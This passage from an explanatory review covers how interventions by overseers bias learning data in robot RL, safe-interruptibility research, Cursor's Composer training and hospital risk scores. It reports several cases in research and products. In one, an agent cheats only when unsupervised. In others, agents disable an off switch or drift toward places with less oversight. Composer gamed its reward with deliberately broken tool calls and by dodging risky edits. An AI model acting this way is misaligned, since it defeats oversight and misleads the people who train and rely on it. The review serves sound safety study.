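However, A is zero whenever the critic already gives the operator's action a higher value than the robot's. If the critic gives the operator's action 0.61 and the robot's 0.60, PACT changes nothing, even if the robot's action would have ended in failure and should have a value of 0. The method corrects the order of the two actions but can't supply the missing outcome. Liu and colleagues describe the correction as directional and say that it does not give a precise value for each step. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adds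 that human actions can remain undervalued even with this kind of ranking, and uses a separate reference learned from successful human experience.

The PACT researchers also compared each critic's values with the discounted reward that the runs later earned. In the bad stretches, HIL-SERL's values were on average 0.02 to 0.11 above that reward, depending on the task, and PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below it. But an operator helped these runs succeed, so the reward includes the effect of the rescue. Where the robot alone would have failed, the correct value is much lower than that reward. The comparison therefore shows that PACT reduces the values, but not whether it reduces them enough.

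Another approach is to give the steps before a takeover no credit. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode Outcomes* for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a run with takeovers, they label only the robot's own steps after the last takeover as "success" or "failure". This also keeps the operator's good corrections from counting as bad when the run later fails.

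The robot had two arms and handled soft objects such as a pencil pouch and a paper bag. Success on the three tasks rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22% after the first phase of training, and to at best 92%, 88% and 38% after further training. The method also estimates how quickly each action advances the task, so the gains can't be attributed to the labelling rule alone. The rule leaves an outcome missing where it would otherwise be wrong. The critic therefore learns about failure only from runs in which nobody stepped in and runs that failed after the last takeover, and there are few of either when the operator is careful.

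### Half-finished tasks that look finished

A critic that has seen few failures may also overrate situations in which the robot has done only part of the job. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG, describes a humanoid robot that erases a whiteboard and puts bread into a toaster. When the researchers trained its critic without videos of people doing the task themselves, the critic gave high values to a board the robot had only partly erased. With these videos added, the values followed the actual progress more closely. The videos are not takeovers, but they show recoveries from half-finished states, which are rare in the robot's own runs. The researchers compared the critics on a single run that the critics had not trained on.

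*ROVE* also accounts for the missing failures by penalizing a takeover as much as a failure. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the task succeeds, and a failure earns −500. A takeover also earns −500, even if the operator then completes the task. A mistake 50 steps before a rescued success therefore has a total reward of about −550 instead of about −50. Rewards are not discounted, so the full penalty applies to every earlier step in the run, including the good ones. To offset this, the critic gives more weight to the better outcomes recorded from similar situations.

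The timing of the penalty matters because an operator needs a moment to match their posture to the robot's, and may hesitate or pull the hand back. The researchers apply the penalty at the end of this phase. Applying it at the start of the takeover, with otherwise equal settings, reduced success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three runs out of 20 per setting. Over three rounds of training, the complete system improved from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task.

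### Learning from the interruption alone

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes the task reward. The robot's step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. ReIL, described in the previous section, also penalises takeovers but keeps the task reward. In RLIF, a later success can't raise the value of an earlier mistake, because success earns no reward. The Bellman update also spreads the penalty backwards, so with γ = 0.99 an action ten steps before the penalised one gets a value of about −0.90 if there are no other penalties.

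The robot learns to behave so that nobody interrupts it, and it can learn this without good corrections from the human. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid that situation.

The method does require people to step in at the right times. The researchers assume that the person has some sense of how good each action is, Q_ref, and intervenes with a high probability β, such as 0.95, when

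Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ.

Here π_exp(s) is what the person would do, π(s) is what the robot is about to do, and δ is how much worse the robot's action may be before the person objects. If the robot's action is within that margin, the person intervenes with probability 1 − β. A person can therefore be good at judging the robot's actions but bad at operating the robot.

The researchers then prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V_exp the value of the person's own policy, and V_ref the value of the policy behind their judgement. If the person wouldn't interrupt either of those two policies, then

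V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the learned policy chooses a different action from theirs. For DAgger, the same analysis gives V* − V_exp in place of the minimum.

For example, suppose the highest possible value is 100, the person's own policy is 30 below the best, and the policy behind their judgement is 10 below. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 5, so the limit is 10 + 5 = 15 for RLIF and 30 + 5 = 35 for DAgger. The researchers conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But the proof compares worst cases, so DAgger could still do better on a particular task.

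They tested the method on a simulated hand that turns a pen and on two simulated legged robots. Programs of varying skill acted as the experts. The average scores are scaled so that 100 is the level of a reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, interventions at bad actions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 41 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 30 |
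| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 43 |

On the walking task, RLIF scored 103 with an expert that scored only about 20. Random interventions gave worse results on all three tasks. RLIF learns from the link between interventions and danger, the same link that biases a harm rate computed from the log. In a further test, a person supervised a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every trial and unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

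### People step in when progress stalls

The simulated experts intervened exactly as the theory assumes. *Q-OIL* examined whether people do the same. In the eight-participant study mentioned in the previous section, each person supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL's method, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions. *Q-OIL* also trained a strong reference policy and critic for each task and used them to judge every action afterwards.

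People took over when the robot was not making progress, rather than in response to single bad actions. By the reference critic's estimate, the robot's actions at takeovers were about as good as its other actions, but the value of the situation had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps. A model that predicts takeovers from only the current situation and action is therefore wrong.

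The researchers propose a model in which the chance of an intervention depends on recent progress. It is high if

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ,

meaning that the value has risen by less than δ over the last k steps, and low otherwise. On data held back for testing, this model caught 61% of intervention steps, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions and 8% for random guessing. Only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, but the other two did worse, with 11% and 8%.

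A robot that has just reached a slot and one that has been stuck there for ten seconds can be in the same situation and about to take the same action, but the second is more likely to be interrupted. Correcting the log with weights based on the current step alone would treat the two as equally likely to be interrupted. The log also contains the earlier steps, so an analyst can include them. But weighting needs accurate probabilities of interruption, and the researchers tested only whether the model predicts interventions correctly.

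The choice of gate model can also change which learning method seems best. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the researchers repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The methods ranked in the same order with the progress-based supervisor as with the participants, while results with the supervisor that reacted to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. With real people, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned the tasks within the 8,000- or 12,000-step limit. RLIF's earlier success on a real robot arm shows that it can work when its assumption isn't exactly right, but the simulated comparisons with DAgger may not carry over to human supervisors.

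The operators' corrections were also often poor. After an operator's action, the task took on average 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than before.

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. Each step the operator takes earns a small bonus b, which makes similar actions more attractive to the robot. With a single critic, this bonus could teach the robot to get stuck so that the operator takes over. For example, if b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a 20-step takeover earns about 1.8 in discounted bonuses, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The Bellman update would pass this value back to the mistake that caused the takeover.

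The method avoids this with two critics:

- The task critic has the usual target, r + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′)).
- The optimistic critic has the target r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, π(s′)).

The policy follows the optimistic critic. Both critics use the task critic's value for the next step, so a bonus counts only for the step that earned it. For example, a bonus of 0.1 raises the value of an operator's action from 0.55 to 0.65, but adds nothing to the value of the robot's action before it. Success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with two critics, but fell as the bonus increased with a single critic. The bonuses have less influence as takeovers become rarer.

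Training can reward a correction and also penalise what led to it, because the two signals apply to different actions. RLIF penalises the robot's last step before the takeover, and Q-OIL gives a bonus for the operator's steps afterwards. A robot can learn from the same run not to drift away from the slot and how to get back if it does. The two signals conflict only if the bonus spreads back to the mistake. But the ordinary reward for success still spreads back to the mistake through the task critic, so Q-OIL doesn't remove the error that PACT tries to correct.

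In the tests with four participants, Q-OIL did best. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, it had success rates 10–50% higher than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts with Q-OIL, and never with the best competing method.

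### When a model decides to step in

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, let a trained model make most of the decisions to intervene. Like the people in the Q-OIL study, it reacts to stalled progress. The model estimates the value V of each situation on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates a risk from the last K steps:

R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ γ_rⁱ (ε − (V_{t−i} − V_{t−i−1})), summed from i = 0 to K − 1.

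Here ε is the progress expected per step, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. The risk is high when progress has been too slow for a while and the task is far from done. If the risk passes a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. The policy looks up a similar problem in a memory of earlier interventions and steers the robot towards a good situation that it reached after that intervention. A person still handles the cases that the model can't.

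On five real tasks, average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. When Lin and colleagues, from the same research group, ran a similar comparison for *UniIntervene++*, both systems succeeded in 83.67% of trials, but human control again fell, from 54.0% to 18.8%. The evidence for less human work is therefore stronger than the evidence for higher success.

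As with SafeDAgger's fixed rule, an analyst can calculate whether the model would have intervened at a given step, but positivity fails wherever the risk passes the threshold, because the model always intervenes there.

Earlier rescues can also affect the model through its training data, in which the value rises evenly from 0 to 1 over every successful run. If an operator rescued the robot during such a run, the steps in which it was stuck count as progress, which could make the model slower to detect the same problem later.

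*UniIntervene++* recovers some of the missing evidence by making the robot continue without automated help for a period at regular intervals. It measures how far the robot advances along a demonstrated path, and it lengthens these periods after several good results and shortens them after unsafe ones. The log then records what the robot does alone in situations where it might otherwise have had help. A person can still end a period early for safety, so the log doesn't include what would have happened next in the most dangerous cases.

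The system succeeded in 89.67% of trials. Humans controlled the robot in 0.77% of training steps, while interventions of all kinds took up 56%, most of them by programs. On a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate when tested alone rose from 0% to 88%. Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without the unassisted periods, so it is unclear how much those periods contributed to the result.

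## Agents whose actions are blocked or whose records are dropped

Developers had to correct what the robots in the previous section learned from their rescues. A suitable learning algorithm might make such corrections unnecessary. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked whether an agent that people interrupt during training can learn the same behaviour as one that nobody interrupts.

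In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners would prefer that it fetch boxes. The rewards are correct, but the robot treats the interruptions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns what would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

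### Chosen actions and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe a gate with one extra function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s takes action a with the probability π(a | s) that its policy assigns to it. In their model, the probability that a is executed is

P_A(a | π, s),

which can differ from π(a | s). A gate that forbids an action sets its probability to zero and shares that probability among the others. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers an overseer who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act. The reward and the next situation depend only on the executed action.

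Three of the algorithms they study keep a table of values Q(s, a). After each step, they move the entry for the executed action towards a target, as the robots' critic did in the previous section. The targets differ only in the next action a′ that they assume:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action in the table.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy.
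- Empirical Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next, after the gate.

Suppose an agent can cross a supervised hall or an unsupervised yard. In the hall, a shortcut is worth 10, but nine times out of ten the overseer makes the agent wait instead, which is worth 2. The best action in the yard is worth 5. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the first step, Q-learning assigns a value of 9 to entering the hall and 4.5 to entering the yard, as if the overseer never intervened. The agent enters the hall and is usually stopped, but this never lowers the value of the shortcut, because each interruption updates the value of waiting instead.

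Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions executed in the hall, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. It values the hall at about 2.5 and sends the agent through the yard. If the agent ends up in the hall anyway, it still tries the shortcut, because the entry for the shortcut is still 10. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one at the current step, so it steers the agent towards places with less oversight.

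A third kind of algorithm has no table. Evolution strategies, for example, try out many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most in total. They maximise

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t], with every action drawn from P_A(a | π, s).

This quantity includes the gate's effects, so a policy can score higher by avoiding the overseer or by changing whatever behaviour triggers an intervention. Langlois and Everitt prove that the policy that maximises this quantity is the best one for the environment with the gate in place.

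### A guarantee that needs the blocked data

Langlois and Everitt prove in Theorem 6 that if every action is executed infinitely often in every situation, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the environment without a gate. They prove the same for Virtual Sarsa, provided that its policy also settles on the actions with the highest values.

If the overseer in the hall blocks the shortcut every time, the condition fails. The shortcut's entry is never updated, so it keeps the value it had before training. If the table starts at 0, the agent will treat the shortcut as worthless, and if it starts at 20, the agent will keep trying the shortcut forever, whatever the shortcut's true value. This is the positivity problem from the first section, since the guarantee depends on data that a strict gate removes. Adding random actions to the policy, the usual way to make an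 agent try everything, doesn't help if the gate blocks those too.

Takeovers break the same condition for HIL-SERL's critic, in the previous section, which uses Virtual Sarsa's target.

Orseau and Armstrong meet the condition by letting some interruptions fail. When someone presses the stop button, the agent obeys with probability θ, which rises slowly towards 1. One of their schedules is

θ_t = 1 − c / log t,

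where t counts the steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores about one press in 14 after a million steps and one in 21 after a billion. A smaller c reduces these numbers, but the agent must never stop ignoring presses altogether.

That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but Orseau and Armstrong also mention interrupting a robot on the verge of a cliff, where the schedule would repeatedly let it go over the edge. Their proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that such schedules are designed for an operator who wants to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. It still could not start at 1 for an action that nobody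 has ever let through.

### An overseer, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy once in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

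Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs of 10 million steps. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules when the agent takes no random actions.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
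| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning kept choosing a plan that the supervisor nearly always stopped. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may be the most desirable result, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and cheats in reality. The supervisor would have no reason to stop this policy, so the gated log for evolution strategies would look better than the log for any other algorithm tested.

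Q-learning could learn the value of cheating in reality only because the supervisor sometimes let it through. The agent took a random action 10% of the time during training, so about 7% of the simulated checks showed something other than an exploit.

The other two tests come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments for testing safety. In one, the agent walks to a goal through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to a button that disables the stop. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a pile of gold, which gives a reward of 50. After drinking, 90% of the agent's actions are random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and made the random actions lead mostly away from the gold.

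Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the off switch, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky. The paper gives the number of runs per algorithm as 15 in one place and 10 in another. Each algorithm's final policy was the same across runs, although Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth during training with the off switch.

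No algorithm got both tests right, because both pose the same problem, in which something replaces the action the algorithm chose. Developers can treat the two cases differently by changing which action they record. If the log pairs the result with the chosen action instead of the executed one, the algorithm treats the replacement as a property of the world. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky, but the same change in the off-switch test would give it a reason to press the button. A coding agent's log would have this effect, even if nobody intended it, if it paired the command the agent proposed with the result of a safer command that was run instead.

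### A person who blocks every catastrophe

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe. In each of three Atari games, they defined one event as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

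The agent also received a penalty for each action that the overseer blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. The penalty gives the agent a value for an action that never ran, but this value is the overseer's judgement rather than a measured outcome. If the overseer blocks a harmless action, the log will contain no evidence to correct the mistake.

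Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Learned blockers can fail when an agent reaches situations unlike those in their training data.

Because the log recorded blocked proposals, Saunders and colleagues could count what the agent would have done without the gate. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of games, so it was not safe on its own despite its perfect safety record under the gate. The rate fell to 0.3% when they stopped further learning, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting the danger as it learned other things. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action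 varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

Counting attempts works well here because the action causes the catastrophe immediately. If an overseer vetoes commands that might have caused harm an hour later, we can't tell from the number of vetoes how many of those commands would have been harmful.

The researchers also calculated the cost of the human labels as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching. Labels therefore get more expensive as an agent gets safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a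 game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it can fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

### Deleting the interrupted runs

A simpler way to stop an agent from learning about interruptions might be to delete every run that contains one. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post cited in Orseau and Armstrong's paper, shows how this can go wrong. An agent chooses between action *b*, which is worth 1/2, and action *a*, which is worth 1/3 on average. After action *a*, some runs pass through a situation where an overseer always interrupts. If the developers delete those runs, the remaining runs that start with action *a* average 2/3. The agent then prefers *a*, the worse action, and gets interrupted more often. More training doesn't remove the error, because the developers keep deleting the same kind of run.

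El Mhamdi and colleagues show when deletion is harmless. They remove single steps instead of whole runs. Let Θ be 1 if somebody interrupted a step and 0 otherwise, x the situation, a the action, y the next situation and r the reward. The remaining steps give a fair picture of what an action leads to if

P(Θ | y, r, x, a) = P(Θ | x, a),

meaning that the result of the step tells us nothing more about whether somebody interrupted it. An overseer who decides from the situation and the action alone satisfies this. A developer who deletes steps after seeing how they turned out does not. Even in the harmless case, every action still has to run often enough for the agent to learn from it.

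### Composer's broken tool calls

The data pipeline for a deployed coding model deleted records in the harmful way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trained Composer, the model in its coding tool, on the reactions of real users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version about every five hours.

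Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. The pipeline removed these records afterwards and no person stopped the model, so the records were truncated in the sense used in the first section.

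The theorems above don't cover policy gradient methods, which are how language models usually learn. These methods directly raise the probability of outputs that earned a high reward and lower the probability of those that earned a low one. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple policy gradient method on a gate that favoured actions to which the policy gave a low probability. The method earned −0.54 on average, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for evolution strategies.

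A small calculation can show how discarding records could have produced Cursor's problem. It is an illustration and not Cursor's own derivation. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a real attempt with probability p and a broken call otherwise. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. One attempt in five succeeds, so the average reward for attempts is R = −0.6. In a basic policy gradient method, each update changes the log-odds of an attempt, ln(p / (1 − p)), by

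η p (1 − p) (R − B),

where η is the step size and B is the average reward for broken calls. Discarded calls contribute nothing to the update, which has the same effect as setting B to 0. The change is then negative, so attempts become rarer and broken calls more common. With η = 5 and p = 0.9 at the start, the share of broken calls develops as follows:

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
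| Broken calls | 10% | 13% | 17% | 24% | 35% | 51% |

On an easy task where 90% of attempts succeed, R is 0.8 and broken calls become rarer. Broken calls therefore become more common only on tasks where more than half of the attempts fail, which matches what Cursor saw. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the arithmetic doesn't require any intention on the model's part. The result depends on how the rewards are scaled. If training compared each attempt with the average of the other recorded attempts at the same task, the positive and negative updates would cancel out on average, and this example would show no drift.

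Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the illustration, B becomes −1, R − B becomes 0.4, and attempts become more common again. Cursor could do this because it knew how the discarded examples had turned out, whereas an action vetoed by an overseer has no recorded outcome to restore.

Developers of other language models face a similar choice with answers that run over the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system, warns that penalising such answers can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, which is the reason for leaving them out. It proposes a penalty that grows with length instead. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) measured the effect of one method of leaving them out. Accuracy on the finished answers kept improving during training, but the share of cut-off answers rose, which a check of the finished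 answers alone would have missed.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, likewise found that answers grew towards the length limit faster when training ignored more of the cut-off ones. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving out cut-off answers helped in the first stage of training, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but hurt in the last, with a limit of 32,000. When training a search agent, *Search More, Think Less* (2026) drops over-long failed runs, but if the agent makes a badly formatted tool call, it ends the run at once and gives it a reward of 0.

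### Questions in place of risky edits

Composer's second failure was that it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. If 40% of such edits would earn a reward of 1 and the rest −1, an edit earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. No records were deleted, but the log is missing the reward the edit would have earned, just as if an overseer had vetoed the edit.

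Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it shouldn't penalise every question. But Cursor's reward never made editing the better choice again, and Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

A reward can also push a model the other way, toward acting without confirmation. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained on simulated retail customers, with a reward that checks only the final state of the shop's database. When the researchers hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, an untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with customers who stated everything clearly, it went ahead 78% of the time. Neither reward measured whether the agent was right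 to ask.

Cursor does not report how often Composer made broken calls before or after the fix, or how it changed the reward for edits. It does report that in a test on users of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more edits persisted in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These figures cover the training method as a whole, so they don't show what either fix achieved. Cursor also doesn't explain whether the first figure is a share of the edits made or of all requests. If it is a share of the edits made, a model could improve it just by avoiding risky edits.

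## Hospital warning scores, where treatment hides the outcome

Hospitals use risk scores to find patients who need help before they get worse. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) describes one such system, the Advanced Alert Monitor. Every hour, it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. If the risk is above 5%, it alerts the staff, who review the case and can start a rescue treatment. Clinicians are trying to stop the predicted deterioration, rather than an action by the AI, and if they succeed, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

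A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk patients. Without treatment, 2% of the low-risk group (20 patients) and 20% of the high-risk group (200 patients) would deteriorate. Clinicians treat 10% of the low-risk group and 75% of the high-risk group. Within each group, their choice is unrelated to who would have deteriorated, and the treatment always works. Only 18 low-risk and 50 high-risk patients then deteriorate, so the recorded rate for the high-risk group is 5% instead of 20%. If alerts required a predicted risk above 5%, a new score trained on this record would no longer trigger them for these patients.

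The error can affect patients at other hospitals. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, describe patients whose symptoms were always treated promptly where the training data was collected. A score trained on their good outcomes rates those symptoms as harmless, so clinicians elsewhere who rely on the score alone may leave such patients untreated. Prediction models also commonly get the direction of the effect of blood-pressure drugs wrong, according to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026). People who take these drugs tend to be at higher risk to begin with, so the drugs can look harmful.

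### Retraining a score on the patients it helped

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study what happens when a hospital keeps replacing its score and trains each version on patients treated under the previous one. For a patient with given characteristics, let ρₑ be the score in round e, and let h(z) be the patient's risk once clinicians have responded to a score of z. If each new score fits its data perfectly, then

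ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ).

A higher score leads to more treatment and therefore a lower risk, so h slopes downwards. It maps exactly one score, z₀, to itself. Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start at z₀. If clinicians adjust treatment only slightly in response to the score, the scores settle.

In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% if untreated and 10% if treated. If clinicians treat such patients with a probability equal to the score z, the observed risk is h(z) = 0.5 − 0.4z. Each update sets the score to the risk observed under the previous one, so successive scores are 50%, 30%, 38% and 34.8%, settling at about 36%. The final score correctly predicts these patients' risk given the treatment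 it leads to. But clinicians who follow it treat these patients less often than their untreated risk of 50% calls for, which is why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider a stable score a sufficient goal.

If clinicians instead treat everyone above 20% and nobody below, the scores alternate between 50% and 10% indefinitely. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination. After a successful campaign the disease looks rare, and someone who reads the new data naively could conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

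They also show that a better modelling method can appear worse. In their simulation, two factors determine each patient's risk, and clinicians can change one of them. The first score is crude, sorting patients into only two risk levels, and has an average error of 12.4 percentage points. Logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve, has an average error of only 5.6 points if nobody intervenes. But when clinicians act on the crude score and the researchers train the logistic regression on the resulting data, its error is 19.7 points compared with the patients' risk after the interventions and 21.5 points compared with their risk without them. A hospital comparing these errors with the crude score's 12.4 points would keep the crude score.

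But the simulated interventions are very strong. They also raise the risk of patients with low scores, because the researchers assume that clinicians redistribute a fixed amount of care. In one simulated data set, two patients start with a risk of about 50%, one just above the dividing line and one just below it. Their risks end up at about 20% and 86%, respectively. The simulation shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common.

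### A harmful score that still looks accurate

A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. A score can harm patients while its AUC rises, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023).

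In one example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the people it would have helped.

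Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The model's AUC is 0.60 while everyone receives radiotherapy and 0.70 after the change. It separates the groups better after the change because more of the patients it predicted would die are dying.

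The opposite happens in the hypothetical hospital. If nobody received treatment, a score that separated the two risk groups would have an AUC of 0.73. With treatment, the AUC falls to 0.62 because many of the high-risk patients stay well. Someone who monitored only the AUC might withdraw a score whose use was preventing 152 deteriorations.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one. The same rise in AUC can indicate harm or benefit, depending on that earlier policy and on whether clinicians now treat the patients with the best or the worst prospects. In their simulations, some scores harmed patients while AUC rose, even when treatment effects were ordinary.

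Good calibration, meaning that predicted rates match actual rates, doesn't solve the problem. The researchers prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. If its predictions for each group are right both times, the outcomes in each group haven't changed, so the new treatment policy made no difference.

Testing the score on records from before its introduction avoids the effect of its alerts, but doesn't show how many deteriorations it could prevent. Schuler and colleagues point out that the number it would have flagged is only an upper limit. A score that finds patients who are beyond help can be just as accurate as one that finds patients who would respond to treatment. With hourly scores, the old records also become unrepresentative after the point where the first alert would have occurred, because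 a real alert would have changed the patient's later measurements and therefore the later alerts.

### Patients who leave the record at different times

Patients receive treatment at different times, and the period before treatment still contains information about their untreated risk. One way to use it is to censor each patient at the moment of treatment and apply the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, the standard method for censored data. For each time tᵢ at which somebody deteriorates, let dᵢ be the number who do so and nᵢ the number under observation just before. The estimated probability of getting past time t without deteriorating is

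S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all times tᵢ up to t.

Suppose one of ten patients deteriorates on day 1. Clinicians then treat four of the others, and one of the remaining five deteriorates on day 2. The estimate is S = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated risk without treatment is 28% over two days.

This calculation assumes that the four treated patients would have had the same one-in-five risk on day 2 as the five who stayed untreated. That assumption is usually wrong on a hospital ward, because clinicians treat the patients who look worst. Tsiatis's result from the first section means that the recorded times alone can't show how wrong it is.

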